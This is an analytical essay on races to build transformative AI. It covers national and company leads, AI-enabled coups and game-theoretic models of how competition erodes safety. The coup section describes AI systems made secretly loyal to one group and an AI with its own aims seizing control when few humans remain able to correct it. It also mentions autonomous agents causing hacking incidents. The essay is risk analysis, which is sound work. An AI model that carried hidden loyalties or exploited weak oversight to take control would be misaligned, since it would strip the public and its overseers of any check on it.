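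Extensive access to a company's data does not settle the matter either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The rankings may also keep showing a gap that theft has closed, since a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without stealing it, by training their own system on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against distillation with its November release, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. This suggests that the company takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how much its rivals have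 gained.

### How a small group could take power

If a country develops transformative AI first, a few people within it could end up holding the power that AI brings. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could seize a state using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They argue that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and that these people can refuse orders, leak plans or change sides. AI that did their work would remove that check.

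Refusal by staff would matter much less if an institution replaced them with AI systems that obey only the person at the top. Such systems would follow an order to close a parliament, which human officers might hesitate to do. A leader could make the change openly, presenting it as a way to save money or make the army faster.

A different danger is that someone who helps develop a system could make it secretly loyal to one person or group, and the loyalty might be hard to detect. An army or ministry could then adopt the system, believing that it served the law. The person behind it would not need to hold public office, so the usual checks on politicians and generals would be aimed at the wrong people.

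A few people might also have exclusive access to the best systems. Davidson and colleagues distinguish between one AI project getting far ahead of the others and a few people inside a leading project controlling what it has built. Companies already decide who may use their strongest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered on two sets of terms. Everybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. These limits exist to prevent misuse and don't suggest that anyone is planning a coup, but they show that an AI company can reserve abilities for a few people, including its own leaders.

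*AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of its report, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and warns that they could succeed even in established democracies. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) lists three routes: subverting the existing armed forces, building a private force that AI controls, and using AI from elected office to dismantle checks and balances. Heads of state seem best placed for the last route because they already have lawful authority and could take many small steps that each look defensible. A company's leaders would have to acquire weapons or get control of the army's, and the state would probably notice a private army.

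How likely a coup is depends mostly on how much human cooperation AI can replace. Drones, for example, need people willing to fuel and repair them, at least until robots can do that work. Competition also helps the defenders, because a threatened government can use rival companies' systems if they are nearly as good. A lead of seven weeks also leaves little time to plan and carry out a coup. The danger grows if one project gets a long lead that outsiders cannot see.

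An attempted coup might also put the AI itself in charge. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with planning and the use of force, while keeping few people around who could correct or stop those systems. If the systems had aims of their own, this would be their best opportunity to take control.

### How uncertain is the outcome at each level?

Among countries, the evidence favours the United States if transformative AI arrives soon. Confidence in that forecast should fall for later dates, because theft or a change of policy could close a gap of months. Rendall and colleagues stress that an American victory is not guaranteed, and think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the gap exists partly because China has not tried as hard as it could, and it might shrink if China tried harder.

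It is far less certain which company will be first than which country. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that an American company will be first, and four American companies share that chance equally. Each then has a chance of about 19 percent. In that case, an American company will probably win, but each of the four will probably lose, so a chief executive has much more reason than a president to plan for defeat.

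There is no comparable record for estimating the risk that a small group seizes power. Past coups are a poor guide because they depended on human followers, and nobody has yet carried out the kind of coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe. The risk also differs between countries, since it depends on who commands the armed forces and whether courts and legislatures can still stop them.

The chance that an AI system ends up in control is the hardest to estimate. Autonomous AI agents caused several hacking incidents in 2026, which The Indian Express links to the calls for a slowdown. The incidents show that such agents can do real harm, but taking power and keeping it against human resistance would require much more.

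Faster AI progress could make it easier to predict which country will be first, but harder to predict which people or AI systems will hold power there. If AI research accelerated sharply in the next year or two, China would have less time to catch up, so a forecast that an American project will be first would be more likely to be right. A few people in that project would also be more likely to have a long, hidden lead, and they would have little time to check their own systems.

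## Why does a race to be first make developers less careful?

A developer that spends a month testing a new system gives its rivals a month to catch up. If being first is valuable enough, the developer and its rivals all have a reason to cut testing short. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this incentive. Later work on AI races often returns to the model, partly because checking its result takes only a few lines of algebra.

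### A race with one finish line

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which measures how fast it could go without precautions, and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

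Each team's payoff is:

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by going slightly below s − D. The follower would then have a chance of almost s − D of winning safely, which is also its expected payoff. If it holds back, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, the chance that the leader's AI is safe times what that outcome is worth to the follower. It holds back if

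s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, the safest level that still keeps the follower out, or full safety if D/e is more than 1.

With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader starts at full safety, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8, and it prefers a nearly 80 percent chance of a safe win to certain defeat. The leader then lowers its own safety slightly to get back in front, and the follower responds by lowering its safety again. This continues until the leader reaches 0.2, when the follower would have to give up all safety to overtake it, and certain disaster is no better for the follower than losing. If e is 0.5, they stop when the leader reaches 0.4, and the risk is 60 percent.

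Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Their formula gives these risks of disaster when μ is 1:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

In the top row, where e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. The average gap between the best two of n random draws from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1), so the average safety is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

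A higher μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Only the ratio of μ to enmity (e) affects the risk, so doubling μ has the same effect as halving e. When μ is close to zero, no team takes precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely fixes μ, though funders could favour lines of research where taking risks gains little speed. They are more hopeful about reducing enmity, which rivals could do by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds pledges to give away part of the winner's profits to the model and shows that they work in the same way.

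### More competitors

Extra teams raise the risk in this model because the second-best team is then usually closer to the best. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for a different reason, using an economic model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

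Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they keep racing even though building AGI now has a negative expected value for all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. Building AGI is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a firm without rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −8, because the firm suffers any catastrophe and gains nothing from success. Joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth −5, so the firm joins.

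UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions to develop it. This would also give them a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone.

When the number of firms is below the critical number, giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer and speeds up its development. Restricting chips could therefore make AGI less safe if there are only a few firms. Mergers would reduce the number of firms in the race, but a government threatened by an AI-enabled coup would then have fewer rival AI systems to turn to.

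### How much of the speed comes from rivalry?

Besides fearing that they will lose, companies may hurry because they want profits sooner and because much of the danger they create falls on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these motives in a model of three companies that choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any one company destroys the value of all three.

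Going slower usually lowers the danger in the model because safety researchers have more time to learn. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the accumulated danger by more than a certain hurdle. For N companies the hurdle is

r + (N − 1)·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

The first term, r, is the cost of waiting for profits, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. The middle term arises because a company that slows down alone bears the whole cost of its delay, while its rivals share the benefit of lower risk. The last term reflects the contest for commercial leadership, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning it. With three companies, the terms are 0.25, 0.5 and 7.5 percent a month, which add up to about 8.3 percent. A rule that slowed every company equally would have a hurdle of only 0.25 percent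 a month, since no company would lose ground to a rival.

| What the companies respond to | Computing power spent on research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three motives | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A prize for speed, but each counts all the danger its research adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

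Removing the prize for speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each company already counts all the danger it adds, removing the prize closes only the remaining 39 percent. The order matters because the motives multiply each other, so a company that ignores most of the danger will take larger risks for the same prize. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap. When Gan lowers the risk of a full-speed race to 25 percent, its average share falls to 44 percent.

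These figures illustrate how the motives interact, but they are not measurements of real companies. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then sets κ to produce that result. Gan therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other two motives cannot explain. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk of a full-speed race is below about 12 percent, impatience and disregard for others are enough to push companies past the assumed speed without any prize. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of catastrophe of 5 to 10 percent, though the researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed race.

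The chance of catastrophe rises with the number of racing companies, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. This agrees with the two earlier models, but all three assume a large reward for being first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate observations would be.

The models differ on how much one careful company can achieve. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a firm credibly commits to more safety, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, if only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent when all companies follow the rule. If the prize were smaller, rivals could even speed up in response to modest restraint.

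Extra safety work can also encourage faster racing. In Gan's model, every company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The companies respond by raising their research share to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety work would reduce the risk to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, to do little to slow the race. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

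### When would regulation help?

Developers in a race can be too careful as well as too careless, at least from their own point of view. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of teams that copy whichever strategies are earning the most. Careless teams move v times as fast as careful ones but lose everything with probability p.

When the prize is large and close, two careful teams can expect to share it. Two careless teams would share it v times sooner, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Careless development is therefore worse for both if v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

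p > 1 − 1/v

Carelessness can still spread above this threshold because a careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Against an even mix of careful and careless rivals, a careless team earns three times v(1 − p) for every 1 that a careful team earns. Copying favours the careful teams only if

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the effect of regulation depends on the chance that carelessness leads to disaster. Below 33 percent, every team gains from cutting corners, and regulation would reduce those gains. Between 33 and 78 percent, carelessness spreads even though all the teams would do better if they were careful, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, teams choose safety without regulation. In much longer races, where regular earnings matter more than the final prize, careful strategies can spread even when taking risks would earn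 more, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk in those cases.

That recommendation depends on who would suffer from a failure. The model includes only the teams' payoffs. A team might find it worth risking a 30 percent chance of losing its own investment to move faster, but the calculation is very different if failure could kill people outside the race. Han and colleagues report that their results still hold when the racing teams share the losses, but this does not cover harm to outsiders.

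*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is one of the few direct tests of how people behave in such a race. The 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice increased the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

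The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People chose the unsafe option about equally often when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people tended to copy their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of switching to the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

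The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often if both players had just played safe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The pattern was also absent among players whose own last choice had been unsafe. The experiment gives some evidence that carelessness spreads between competitors, though people playing for small sums online may behave differently from company boards.

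### Dropping the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues assume a race with a single finish line. Today's companies keep overtaking one another and earn money along the way, which may give them more reason to protect what they have. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that never ends. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

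Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race, and by 5 percent if they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off slowing down once that risk exceeds about 5 percent a year, but each might still be tempted to get ahead of the other. They race when the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest, without any agreement, when it is high. At risk levels in between, either outcome is stable, and each firm races if it expects the other to race. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but a race is still possible even if that research nearly keeps pace with development. Restraint also carries some risk, since a leader may advance some way beyond what is known to be safe before it pauses.

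Higher risk has the opposite effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms everyone. A more damaging catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy AI at an expected loss, because a firm that holds back gives up the prize and is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes. Whether danger slows a race therefore seems to depend on whether firms expect a final prize or a continuing stream of profits. If the first developer could gain a decisive advantage, this winner-take-most model would be the better guide.

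Some precautions, such as delaying a release for more tests, plausibly slow development. Rendall and colleagues make the broader claim that it is generally faster and easier to build AGI without regard for safety. But customers also want systems that work, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the benefits of reliable systems, along with liability and coordination, among the things that can stop competition from reducing safety.

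The risk in the model of Armstrong and colleagues can fall sharply if developers can reach a safety level of 0.6 without losing any speed. A follower then gains nothing by going below 0.6, and a leader who is 0.2 ahead can raise its safety level to 0.8 without falling behind. With enmity at e = 1, the risk is 20 percent instead of 80. A larger lead still makes the leader safer, but in this example reducing enmity to 0.5 no longer helps. Competition would then mainly threaten precautions that customers do not notice or pay for, such as tests for rare catastrophic failures.

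Slowing down isn't always safer. In Gan's model, existing systems remain dangerous while developers wait, so if safety researchers learned nothing in the meantime, delay would only prolong the danger.

The last assumption is that a disaster hurts every team equally. Suppose instead that the team responsible loses an extra 1, as much as a safe win is worth. With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the same reasoning as before gives a safety level of 0.7, and the risk falls from 80 to 30 percent. A larger lead and lower enmity both still make the leader safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* likewise finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment, even when the danger is existential. To work in that case, the penalty would have to apply before the disaster, for example through a deposit or compulsory insurance, because afterwards there might be no court to impose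 it or company to pay it.

Most of the people a disaster would harm are not in the race. Developers who think only of their own losses will therefore accept more danger than the public would, even if they all agree with one another. Fudenberg and Koh, for instance, model firms that care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society.

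## Is the race safer when rivals know who is ahead?

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the follower knows exactly how far behind it is. Real developers keep their best systems private, so their rivals have to guess, and a wrong guess can make a rival careless. During the Second World War, the United States did not know how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think this partly explains why the Manhattan Project put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller had privately asked for a delay because he feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere.

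Better intelligence about Germany might have given the Manhattan Project time for more calculations. But if it had shown that the two countries were level, both would have had more reason to hurry. Good news doesn't always make a race safer either. Daniel Ellsberg, whom Emery and his co-authors cite, notes that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

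### Three levels of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. In 2013, they thought the first case was close to the truth, because researchers knew what money and staff they had but not how hard AI was to develop or which approaches would lead to it.

With two teams, enmity e and a maximum capability of μ, the winner's safety level (which cannot exceed 1) is:

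- nobody knows: μ/(2e)
- each knows its own: x/(1 + e), where x is the winner's capability
- everybody knows: D/e, where D is the winner's lead

The top formula comes from balancing the gain from lowering safety against the loss. A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. If it lowers its safety s by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. It also loses d/2, because it is less safe in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(2e).

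The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When capabilities are private, so that each team knows only its own, weak teams cut corners, and the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, teams that are close together cut corners, even if both are strong. As skill becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so public knowledge becomes more dangerous relative to private knowledge.

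Public knowledge is therefore the most dangerous condition when rivals are bitter or skill matters a lot. It is never safer than private knowledge at an enmity of 1, but at 0.5 it is safer until μ reaches about 1.7. The paper's abstract claims more broadly that danger increases the more teams know, but the paper's formulas contradict this in the third row of the table.

No rule can stop a company from knowing how good its own models are, so the useful comparison for governments today is between keeping that knowledge private and making it public.

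### When a small lead does not settle the race

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery and colleagues add luck. A team's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two teams' scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the original one.

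They solve it for the same three levels of knowledge. Ignorance is still at least as safe as the alternatives, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. In their main numerical case, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6.

When teams' capabilities are public, some teams learn that they are far apart. If luck matters, these teams gain little by cutting corners, so they become careful quickly, and only close rivals keep taking large risks. A team that knows only its own capability can never rule out a close race, so it is slower to become careful.

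Publicity also adds little risk at the extreme in this example. For the same values, the original formulas give a risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are private or public, and 20 percent if nobody knows anyone's capabilities.

Emery and colleagues expect a decisive race if progress comes mostly from adding computing power to known methods, and a less decisive one if nobody knows which algorithms will work. The top position in Epoch AI's index changes often, which suggests that a small lead today only weakly predicts who will finally win. This favours openness, but that could change near the end of the race, when there is less time for the order to change by luck. The paper is a preliminary draft and relies on simulations for this comparison, so its result shows only that a threshold can exist, not that the threshold is 6.

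### Hidden progress

Teams in both of these models choose their safety level once. If developers can adjust as they go, knowing a rival's capability also lets each one respond when the other pulls ahead.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh extend their endless race to firms that develop models internally and deploy them after a fixed delay. Each firm sees only what its rival has deployed. It advances at the pace of safety knowledge as long as its rival appears to do the same, and races permanently once it sees that the rival has gone faster. If safety knowledge advances at half the firms' full speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react, and keeps that lead afterward.

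How much delay the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, and firms discount future profits by 15 percent a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, their formula gives these limits:

| Yearly risk from racing | Longest delay at which restraint can hold |
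|---|---|
| below 5% | none |
| 5.1% | about 10 weeks |
| 5.5% | about 1 year |
| 7% | nearly 5 years |
| 10% or more | any |

Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile. At higher risks, a firm has little to gain from cheating even if nobody notices for years. The figures depend on the invented profits and discount rate. Detecting cheating quickly doesn't guarantee restraint either, because firms that expect each other to race may still race.

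Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their unreleased models. The evaluator would only need to report how capable the models are. It could leave out how the company built them, the kind of detail that Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment.

Their result does not refute the warning about close rivals. If the race will last for years, a developer that learns it is level with its rival can reciprocate the rival's restraint. But if either could win next month, there may be no later round in which to punish cheating, so the model with a single finish line is the better guide.

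### When would a leader help its rival?

A leader could also share some of its discoveries with a rival that agrees to give up the most dangerous line of work. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines this kind of deal, using the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under the treaty, nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that agree not to seek nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) passes on much of the technical knowledge.

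In one model, two states accumulate knowledge through discoveries that arrive at unpredictable times. Some discoveries turn out to harm both states once either one deploys them. The state that first builds transformative AI gains a prize, and the other suffers a loss.

A leader that shares its discoveries removes a competitor and reduces the number of risky deployments. The follower receives discoveries the leader has already tested, so it avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, and neither state duplicates the other's work. The leader gains if these benefits outweigh the disadvantage of giving its rival more knowledge.

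Whether the leader and the follower both accept a deal depends on the gap between them. If ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, the leader can persuade the follower to stay out of the race as long as the follower is far enough behind. If ordinary advances are more valuable and the prize for being first is large, the follower must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In some cases the gap must be moderate, because a follower that is almost level would rather try to win, and one that is very far behind cannot threaten the leader enough to make it share.

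Sharing knowledge can persuade a follower to stay out of the race when money cannot. If the leader paid the follower every year to stay out, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, so a follower who foresees this refuses the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the follower could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the follower able to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal.

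Neither side needs to observe the other perfectly. A leader that hides a discovery probably also has to keep it out of its products, and so loses some profit. Deciding how much research is a fair share is harder. Stafford and Trager suggest sharing all research up to a certain date, or disclosing agreed milestones on a schedule.

The nuclear comparison only partly supports the idea. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have. But alliances also explain some of that restraint, and critics think civilian assistance helped spread weapons technology. This risk could be greater with AI, since research that improves a harmless product may also help its owner build a far more powerful system.

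Sharing without a promise of restraint could make a race more dangerous. In the basic model with public capabilities, if sharing halves the lead, it must also halve enmity to keep the risk the same.

Gan considers complete openness, in which companies publish every capability finding immediately. All of them work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead. Each company's research also makes every company's systems more dangerous, including its own, so the companies choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule. Openness would achieve less in practice, because companies publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

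### What should developers reveal?

"Transparency" can mean publishing a model's capabilities, the results of safety research or a developer's intentions, and these affect a race differently.

Publishing capabilities helps most when the race still has a long way to go and a small lead does little to decide who wins. It is most dangerous when bitter rivals are close to each other and to developing transformative AI. An evaluator might avoid part of this danger by confirming only that each company's capabilities are within an agreed limit, without publishing who is ahead. The companies would learn whether any of them had pulled far ahead, but not exactly how close they were.

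Safety findings can make every developer's systems safer without revealing who leads. They matter more if the losers' systems can also cause a disaster. In that case, Emery and colleagues find, each developer relies on the others' precautions and takes fewer of its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, enmity is 1, and half of the safety depends on the loser, each team chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's safety mattered. A safe design that everyone could copy would reduce this problem. But a safety finding may also reveal how a model works, and in Gan's simulations companies respond to extra safety work partly by racing faster.

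Intentions are harder to reveal credibly. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce a model of two firms that would each like to stop if the other did. In the model, stopping is permanent, the danger ends when both firms have stopped, and each learns that the other has stopped after a random delay. Each firm also believes its rival may be the kind that never stops.

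Faster news can make this situation worse before it makes it better. In one example, a race lasts one period on average before disaster, and each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop.

- If news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, the firms can both stop on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would take too long. They may also race forever.
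- If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Neither stops, and disaster is certain.
- If it takes less than about 0.6 periods, stopping first can pay, because a willing rival will soon follow.

If each firm put the chance at about 12 percent or more, the dangerous middle range would disappear. A little more trust can therefore remove this range, which would otherwise require much faster monitoring.

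A developer could also reveal what it would do if it won. Promising rivals a share of the benefits would lower enmity, but only if they believed the promise.

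## Should a state race if it believes the winner takes all?

A government that does not believe its rival's promises may conclude that it has to win the race itself. It may reason that someone will build superintelligence and that whoever does will dominate everyone else. In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner expected those who have superintelligence to have "complete dominance over those who don't". A democracy that distrusts China would therefore rather be first than leave the technology to the Communist Party.

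Advocates of racing add that a large lead gives a state time for safety work. A state twelve months ahead could spend six months on testing and still finish first, while a state level with its rival could hardly spare a week. This helps only if the leader uses that time for testing.

*The Manhattan Trap* opposes racing, but it gives an example of why a state might race even if it takes the danger seriously. In the example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build the technology. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control itself, since China would either lose control too or gain a decisive military advantage. A government that cares above all about its own survival will race, because racing carries the smaller risk.

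Unilateral restraint looks naive to a state that believes the winner takes all. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

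Some company leaders and politicians support staying ahead. Besides Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman argued in 2024 that a democratic vision for AI must prevail over an authoritarian one. Quaggin's *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks have voiced concern about China eroding the American lead. President Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He rejected global regulation at the Shenzhen summit, adding that "we won't allow that to happen", according to The Daily Jagran.

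These politicians want a general lead in AI, which a country could pursue by putting better AI into its factories, hospitals and armed forces without developing superintelligence. The arguments below concern only the race to build superintelligence, or general AI that could also overpower every other state.

### Could winning defeat the purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* starts from two beliefs that motivate the race: that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. It argues that if both are true, a rival that is about to lose has good reason to attack or sabotage the leading project.

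Even if the leading state finishes its system, it could lose control of it, and a system that can defeat every army in the world can also defeat its owner. Loss of control is also more likely if the state is right that the winner takes all. Rivals could match gradual progress, so the winner's advantage would probably have to come from a sudden leap in capability, which would leave little time to check the system.

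A state that races to protect democracy from China could lose its own democracy even if it wins and keeps control of the AI. The few people running the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals. Racing increases this danger because the project has to be fast and secret, which leaves little room for public oversight.

To benefit from winning, a state must avoid war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home. In the earlier example, racing carried a 10 percent risk. Suppose it also carries an 8 percent chance of war and a 5 percent chance that a small group takes over. The chance that at least one of these happens is 1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95), or 21 percent, slightly more than the 20 percent risk of holding back. The added figures are invented, but they show that a calculation favouring racing can change once it includes more than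 one way to fail.

The argument also weakens the claim that a lead gives a state time for testing. A large lead does leave plenty of time, but it also gives the rival the most reason to use force. A rival close enough to still hope to win has less reason to attack, but then the leader has no time to spare.

The weakest step in the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* is the inference from a decisive advantage to a sudden leap. In Sytsma's economic model, a leader can pull decisively ahead over about ten years, leaving more time to solve problems of control. *The Manhattan Trap* considers a gradual victory less likely because rivals would see it coming and the technology would spread. The paper also takes no position on how likely loss of control is, so a government that puts the chance at 1 percent could accept most of the argument and still race. The argument shows that racing is more dangerous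 than its advocates tend to admit, but whether it is more dangerous than holding back depends on what the rival would do.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The table gives one state's payoffs, and its rival faces the same choice.

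| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 12 | 1 |

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the dangers of superintelligence turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if its rival does too. Only one payoff has to change for this to happen: racing while the rival holds back must become worse for a state than both holding back.

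| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual order, the paper's own table would make restraint the better choice even against a racing rival. That contradicts its text, which the figures here follow.)

In the trust dilemma, a state that is sure its rival will hold back does not want to race, because racing would risk disaster to counter a threat that does not exist. A state races only out of fear that its rival will race. Joint restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither side gains by changing course alone.

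How much trust a state needs depends on how bad it would be to hold back alone. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. With these payoffs, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. If holding back alone were worth −20 instead of 0, q would have to be above about 72 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better even if the state is certain that its rival will hold back.

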